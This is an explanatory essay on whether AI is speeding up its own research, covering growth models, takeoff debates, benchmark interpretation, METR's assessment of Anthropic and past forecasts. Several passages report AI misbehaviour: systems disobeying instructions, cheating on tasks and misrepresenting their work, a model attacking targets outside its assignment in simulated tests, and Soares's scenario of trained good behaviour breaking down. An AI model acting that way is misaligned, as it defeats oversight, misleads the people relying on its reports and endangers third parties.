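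The third link is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff in an Anthropic survey estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% per point, below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not sustaining itself over this period, though it seems to be getting stronger.

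This conclusion is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. The figure also covers people's own tasks, and research depends on chips as well as people. But modest changes in the inputs could reverse the conclusion. If *r* were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a fourfold gain would be just enough to pass it.

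The 9% is also an average, and productivity may not have risen evenly. If it rose from two to four times its original level over the last four of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so older averages may be a poor guide to the loop's current strength. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

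The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026 and attracted attention partly because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This definition doesn't require anything to become infinite. They think AI is on track to automate most, possibly all, AI research within a few years.

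Their central argument is that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. The leading companies employ thousands, but if AI reached expert level at about the cost of running today's systems, one company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. To show that numbers matter, they argue that progress would slow dramatically if companies had only a tenth as many researchers. This is good evidence that labour matters now, when people and chips are roughly in balance, but weaker evidence that extra researchers would help as much once there were millions of them.

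Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two September papers should not count as independent confirmation. The wider literature also comes from a small group of researchers. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and Whitfill is among Cunningham's. These researchers may be right to agree, but an error in a shared assumption would affect most of the published estimates.

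### Would the break be sharp?

Long before these estimates, people who expected AI to transform the world disagreed about how abruptly it would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a sharp break. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with developing Good's idea into recursive self-improvement. In a 2008 post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that a process that feeds its improvements back into itself should either peter out or explode, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

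The growth model supports him in the long run but allows more intermediate outcomes than this suggests. Within 0.02 of the threshold on either side, progress looks much like steady growth over a thousandfold improvement in software. At 0.2 above or below, the outcomes are very different. If λ is 0.6, Ho and Whitfill's estimates imply a value 0.1 to 0.28 above the threshold, which leads to an explosion that becomes obvious only after many doublings.

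Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in structure, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. He took this as evidence that a small improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, so AI might go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little in between.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at AI research, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already speeds up research and brings in money. He also thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI developers want useful abilities at every stage, so they should find the intermediate improvements. His argument fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps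 are rarer in the measures people care about most.

Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. People often call his view "slow takeoff", but in it AI changes the world earlier than in Yudkowsky's view, because weaker systems already have large effects.

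In 2022, Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a different kind of break, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point start to carry over to many new fields at once, as human intelligence carried over from hunting to physics. The habits its developers had trained into it, such as following instructions, would not carry over in the same way, so the system would stop behaving as they intended at about the same time as it became far more capable. This could happen without recursive self-improvement, though self-improvement might make it faster.

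| Author | Before the break | At the break |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI has limited effects on the economy | One project pulls far ahead of everyone else in a short time |
| Christiano | Several rivals have similar systems, and the economy grows unusually fast for years | Growth that is already very fast becomes faster still, with no single leap |
| Soares | Trained systems seem to behave well in tests | Abilities spread to many fields at once, and good behaviour breaks down in the new situations |

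Developments so far fit part of Christiano's account. AI systems that fall well short of the best researchers already do much of the work inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But the effects on the wider economy are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

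Soares's prediction is harder to assess. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. It is somewhat encouraging that developers are learning about this behaviour gradually and can try to correct it. But corrections that work on today's systems might fail on much more capable ones, as Soares feared.

Whether AI progress looks more like Christiano's prediction or Yudkowsky's may also depend on who is observing it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate in fields with quick automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics, before it does in the rest of the economy. Researchers inside a company might then see several years of increasingly useful AI assistants, as Christiano predicted. If the company kept its best systems for its own research, an economist who tracked only world output would see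 almost no effect until those systems became good at other work. To the economist, the change would look much more like the one Yudkowsky described.

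## Do the measurements show jumps, acceleration or steady growth?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, models should improve by more each year than they did the year before. Benchmark scores may not show this reliably, because a score can leap from almost zero to almost perfect while the underlying ability grows at a constant rate.

### How steady progress can fill a benchmark in 18 months

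Suppose every item on a benchmark is equally hard. A model's odds of solving one are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, and the natural logarithm of those odds is measured in logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, a 5% chance is about −3, and a 95% chance is about +3. Now suppose ability rises by 4 logits a year, so the odds multiply by about 55 each year.

| Time | Logits | Score |
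|---|---|---|
| Start | −11 | 0.002% |
| 1 year | −7 | 0.1% |
| 2 years | −3 | 5% |
| 2.5 years | −1 | 27% |
| 3 years | +1 | 73% |
| 3.5 years | +3 | 95% |
| 4.5 years | +7 | 99.9% |

The model's ability rises at a steady rate, but its score barely changes for the first two years. The score then goes from 5% to 95% in about 18 months and levels off because the model already passes almost every item.

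Real benchmarks mix easier and harder items, so scores rise more slowly than they would if every item were equally hard. If the difficulties are spread evenly over 12 logits, going from 5% to 95% takes about three years. Scores on a benchmark and its harder replacement also aren't comparable, so they can't be joined into a long-term trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out.

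One of the fastest rises in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score among leading models was 0.5% when the test was released in March. Its later reports give 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In percentage points, scores rose roughly three times as fast in the second interval as in the first. In logits, the gains are about 4.5 in four months and 1.4 in six weeks, or roughly 13 and 12 a year, so the scores are compatible with a constant but very fast rate. This is a rough check, because the scores come from only three models and the puzzles are not all equally hard.

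Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model. Changing the harness added more logits than the whole improvement from March to September with the standard harness. Logits exaggerate small differences near 100%, but the difference between March's 0.5% and September's 99.9% still reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

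On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, reached by Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Steady growth of about 6 logits a year could produce this rise. However, the first score came from 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Epoch released the corrected set in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. Corrections could therefore raise a strong model's score considerably while hardly affecting a model that solved only 5% of the problems. Astra's result is good evidence that it can solve very hard problems, but two scores 14 months apart could equally come from a jump, an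 acceleration or steady growth.

### The faster slope since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less vulnerable to this problem because some of its tests are usually neither too easy nor too hard. It uses 37 tests, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year.

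GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. On either estimate of the slope, Astra was less than two months ahead of the trend. The index therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, and fairly steady growth since. Differences of a point or less mean little, because older models' scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds data and re-estimates the whole scale.

METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes the doubling time falling from about 7 months to about 3.5 months around the time of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The newer rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, or 17-fold growth a year, while *METR Time Horizons* gives about tenfold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later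 estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizons at 80% success, or about sevenfold growth a year.

The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Raising that share from 1% to 50% gives reinforcement learning fifty times as much computing power, on top of any growth in the total budget. After that, the share can at most double.

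It is hard to tell whether this slowdown has begun, because METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first gave that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The range for the 50% figure extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was "at least 16 hours". It regards measurements above that as unreliable with its current tasks.

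Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 80% to 50% as tasks lengthened from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, which is more than three doublings. If a newer model's success rate falls as slowly, completing half of the 16-hour tasks would give it a horizon of 16 hours, and completing 60% would give it a horizon of about 32 hours. With only ten tasks of that length, one extra success would roughly double the estimate.

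The UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability provide the best outside evidence of faster than steady growth. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports results above the earlier trend. The institute's September tests are harder to interpret. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release Astra without its cyber safeguards completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, up from 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That rise, 1.8 logits, would take about five months at the steady rate in the worked example. Nobody had asked for the attack, so the increase may also come partly from a greater tendency to try it rather than from greater skill.

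### Was Claude Mythos a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd reads the chart of the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, as showing about six months of progress between the two models, which puts Mythos about four months ahead of the trend. That lead is far below the ten-year minimum for a jump to count in AI Impacts' historical totals, but it is significant in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

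Two explanations fit this result. Mythos may have been a one-off jump caused by an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, from which Todd infers that it was about five times as large. A company that scales up this much at once gets future improvements early, but it can't keep scaling up at that pace. Alternatively, Anthropic's progress may have already sped up before Mythos, in which case the model simply continued the faster trend.

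Distinguishing these explanations requires results from later models. Suppose the old trend rises by 15 points a year, and a model released in April is 7.5 points above it. If that model was a one-off step, the best model in October should still be about 7.5 points above the old trend. If instead the slope had doubled the previous October, the gap should grow to 15 points.

Anthropic's early estimates show how little could be concluded from the data in April. Placing the change of slope at Opus 4.5 implied that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, while placing it one model later implied 4.3 times. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend, which fits the idea that Mythos departed from it because of its size. Anthropic also said that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in Mythos to human research rather than to help from AI.

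Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend for Epoch's public index. These estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so they are not independent evidence. Still, both results could be right. Anthropic's earlier models had lagged behind those of its rivals, so Mythos could be ahead of Anthropic's trend while only catching up with the industry's.

Later models fit a steeper line better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone are compatible with a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Part of the rise could still be a jump. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, reports Toby Ord's estimate that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for a one-off gain from the larger training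 run. Most plausibly, Mythos was partly a jump and partly a sign of faster progress, but nobody outside Anthropic can determine the proportions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, brought the unreleased models into the public debate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data on training methods, compute and test results. They also interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

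| Estimate | What it describes | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | Compared the slopes before and after |
| About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Overall rate of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026 | Judged the index together with internal evidence |
| About 80% | Share of the current acceleration that comes from using AI | Judged mostly from redacted evidence |

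The first estimate, which is the easiest to check, is a slope 1.9 times as steep, meaning that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Nearly every version gave about twice the old rate, according to Rodriguez.

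Ord's figure of 1.4 lies just outside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is possible because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope after the analyst has chosen the shape of the line, not the possibility that the line should also contain a step.

The second estimate is a judgement of how the rate in October 2026 compares with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a ratio of about two, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes some disagreement within the team. The range of 1.3 to 3 extends beyond the statistical interval at both ends, which is appropriate if the index itself might be misleading.

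METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, so compute could explain a steeper slope only if it began to grow faster, and METR ruled this out. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company can increase its compute steadily on average and still use an unusually large amount on one model.

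The 80% figure is a share of the extra speed, so if Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, it would improve them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR considered other explanations, such as more staff, new data or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, METR reasoned that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. Progress also sped up around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work considerably, and one described people giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked.

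The timing is fairly weak evidence, because much else may have changed at Anthropic in late 2025. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration then, according to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. AI's contribution must therefore have grown as those other causes faded. That could well be true, but the published evidence does little to establish it.

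Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster too. The concern is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement much more than they would for an ordinary scientific result, as METR itself says.

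Some facts support that trust. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement is limited evidence because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a commercial interest in appearing to improve quickly.

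METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A doubled rate doesn't show that the process has become self-sustaining, because that depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

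Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, partly because people answered with little effort. The company as a whole also speeds up less than individual employees do. If a researcher writes an experiment in one hour instead of twelve and then waits a week for the results, the project takes only about 6% less time.

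People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR collected real tasks from 16 experienced software developers and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

That trial used AI from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do. A follow-up by METR (2026) found some evidence of a benefit. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. METR thinks these figures may understate the benefit, because some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI drop out of such an experiment. The trials are therefore better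 evidence that people's estimates are unreliable than of how productive Anthropic's staff are now.

Other researchers raised similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier surveys. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. After staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. According to Todd, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6 times. Todd calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only about 20%, because research also needs compute.

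Records of actual output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that AI coding agents have at least doubled researchers' effective output. As a simplified example, if code has a weight of one third in output and everything else has two thirds, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, so the gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

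### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic also estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so some or all of the increase could come from a change in how the models rate the work.

The share of work handed to AI also follows the same kind of curve as a benchmark score. It starts near zero and can rise very quickly through the middle even if AI improves steadily. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But Anthropic has probably handed over the easiest work first. If the remaining tasks are much harder to delegate, the share could level off well below 100%.

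In September, by contrast, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. That finding is closer to what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there are early signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

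### Real work and the rest of the industry

The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, such as writing programs that either pass their tests or fail. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

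Naam's evidence comes from actual work, so it is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence against a recent acceleration. At a doubling time of four months, we would expect only one doubling between June and October. Employees may also give better models harder and less clearly defined tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable figures. Progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic could therefore have doubled even if real research at OpenAI sped up much less.

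Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR observed that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to help solve famous open problems. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A test that models have almost mastered could not measure such an advance, though one result does not establish a trend.

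Developers can raise scores by tuning models to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. This affects a trend only if the amount of tuning changes. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 28.5 last year, with 3 of those points coming from extra tuning. Without the extra tuning, the rate would be 1.7 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. METR also raises the opposite possibility, that rival companies tuned their models more heavily than Anthropic did.

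The earlier rate might also be a poor baseline, because METR thinks Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. If so, a return to normal would look like acceleration. For example, if the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

The public ECI is the strongest reason not to extend the finding to all of AI. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best public score should have reached about 180 by September 2026. Astra scored 167, close to the old trend. The tests may explain some of the difference, since Todd thinks Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and other tasks that AI agents carry out in many steps. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, which provided some of the clearest evidence in METR's assessment. But some of the difference may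 also exist because Anthropic was catching up. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked this using public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced by it.

The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic has 10% of their combined revenue, the total grows about 4.2-fold over the next year. Once Anthropic has half, the total grows almost sevenfold, even if each company keeps growing at the same rate. The leading companies' revenue growth reportedly rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, but for this reason the rise is weak evidence that AI itself is improving faster.

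Comparable data from other companies would help more than further analysis of Anthropic's. In November, OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models in pretraining had improved over time. It proposed perplexity as a measure of the pace of progress and asked other developers to publish the same data. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Like the loss, perplexity changes smoothly, without the sudden climbs seen in benchmark scores. But it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress.

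If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly in 2027, outsiders may not be able to tell whether its research has reached a bottleneck or the company has chosen to slow down. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and plans to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to make future ones more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

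## How well have forecasters seen changes in AI coming?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised many people who study the pace of AI, including some at METR. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued nine years earlier that experts often fail to see big developments coming, and that anyone waiting for an undeniable sign of advanced AI will wait too long. Since then, forecasters have made enough precise predictions to test parts of his argument.

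### Smoke without an alarm

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) discusses a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10%.

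Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each glanced at the others to see whether they were worried, and saw people who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He expected many signs that advanced AI was coming, but no clear warning. Whenever AI does something impressive, people can argue that the task was easier than it looked, and they are often right. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers learned mostly that a program can play superb chess with methods that are useful for little else.

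He also argued that experts can't tell how close a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fermi made his 10% estimate for a chain reaction three years before he achieved one. Someone who can't see how to build a thing feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. When a breakthrough comes also depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is even less able to predict it.

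These examples are selective, like the studies of famous collapses that seemed to show early-warning signals. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years away. The examples show that confident experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens.

Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' study of technological jumps, replied in her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that embarrassment fully explained the students' behaviour, and argued that people often respond to ambiguous dangers without any alarm. They may act because one person speaks up, for example, or because evidence builds until ignoring it seems stranger than acting on it. If she is right, the lack of a single undeniable signal matters much less than Yudkowsky thought.

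Until advanced AI arrives, nobody can test the claim that there will never be an agreed signal that it is coming. But one of Yudkowsky's social predictions already looks too pessimistic. He wrote that there would never be a time when people could call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid, yet in November 2026 several well-known researchers publicly said it might arrive the following year. He also expected others to keep disputing such claims even then, and they have.

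At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that no program would score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. The Winograd forecast seems to have held for two years, but language models reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the deadline.

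### Forecasts with a deadline

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies a result and a date. These are some of the best-known examples.

| Question | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | August 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, by June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
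| Best accuracy on images altered to fool the program, by June 2022 | August 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by March |

The first three come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, organised with professional forecasters. On MATH, the forecasters expected a score of about 52% in 2025, but it came three years early.

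The forecasters had allowed for the way steady progress can raise a benchmark score quickly. The best MATH score at the start was about 7%, and they predicted 12.7% after one year and 52% after four. That is a gain of about 0.7 logits a year throughout, so they had already assumed steady progress on the appropriate scale. The actual gain was about 2.6 logits in less than a year, nearly four times what they had predicted for a full year.

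Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, in the last days before the contest's deadline. If the contest had ended a week earlier, the forecast would have looked far better.

The olympiad forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually accurately, did worse than the experts on this question. The experts gave the outcome nearly four times as high a probability, although they too thought it very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had also recorded forecasts on this question, partly to test their disagreement about sudden progress. Yudkowsky gave gold by 2025 a chance of more than 16%, while Christiano gave it less than 8%. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he gave it at least twice the probability Christiano did but may also have thought it would probably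 not happen.

AI has not always beaten expectations. Its resistance to altered images improved more slowly than the forecasters predicted. But they consistently underestimated progress in general knowledge and mathematics, where language models improved fastest.

### Why surveys give such different dates

Forecasts of more distant events are much less stable. Yudkowsky describes a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some, asked when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance of this happening within 121 years. Others, asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

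An occupation consists of tasks, so these answers are hard to reconcile. Yudkowsky thinks the difference shows that the researchers were guessing and giving the answers they thought others wanted to hear. A commenter on his essay offers a less damning explanation, which is that the researchers had to give dates for several particular occupations before giving one for all occupations, and may have made each date later than the last for consistency. Either way, at least one of the figures poorly reflects what they believed.

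Later surveys also produced very different dates for tasks and occupations. AI Impacts asked about the two separately in 2022 and 2023. In that one year, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. These shifts are reasonable evidence that recent progress had surprised researchers. But the two dates were still almost 70 years apart in 2023, so neither deserves much trust.

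### A forecast that became obsolete in weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made the time-horizon forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her central estimate at 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

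In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that her forecast was already much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. This was a large revision for one uncertain measurement, but she also had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

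Her new figure was a fairly ordinary extrapolation. A horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 70 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every four months, and about 130 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Most of the revision came from the higher starting point and the faster doubling time, and required no further acceleration.

It may never be possible to score this forecast properly. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and Cotra predicted that her colleagues would struggle to create suitable new tasks. Todd had the same problem in the spring, when he estimated that Claude Mythos would have a horizon of around 40 hours. METR later measured "at least 16 hours", which neither confirms nor refutes his estimate.

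### Predictions that came too soon

People have also been far too optimistic about AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists, although AI has become very good at some parts of reading scans.

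These predictions are famous partly because they failed, so they don't establish how often enthusiasts are wrong, but they show why many researchers became wary of bold forecasts. Hinton's error was different from the one in the MATH forecast because he was predicting what would happen to a job, which depends on regulation, liability and many tasks besides looking at images.

A more recent example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost all intellectual work. The group later judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. By August 2026 even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher"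 before 2029. By the group's definition, AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI.

Three months later the group reversed course. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

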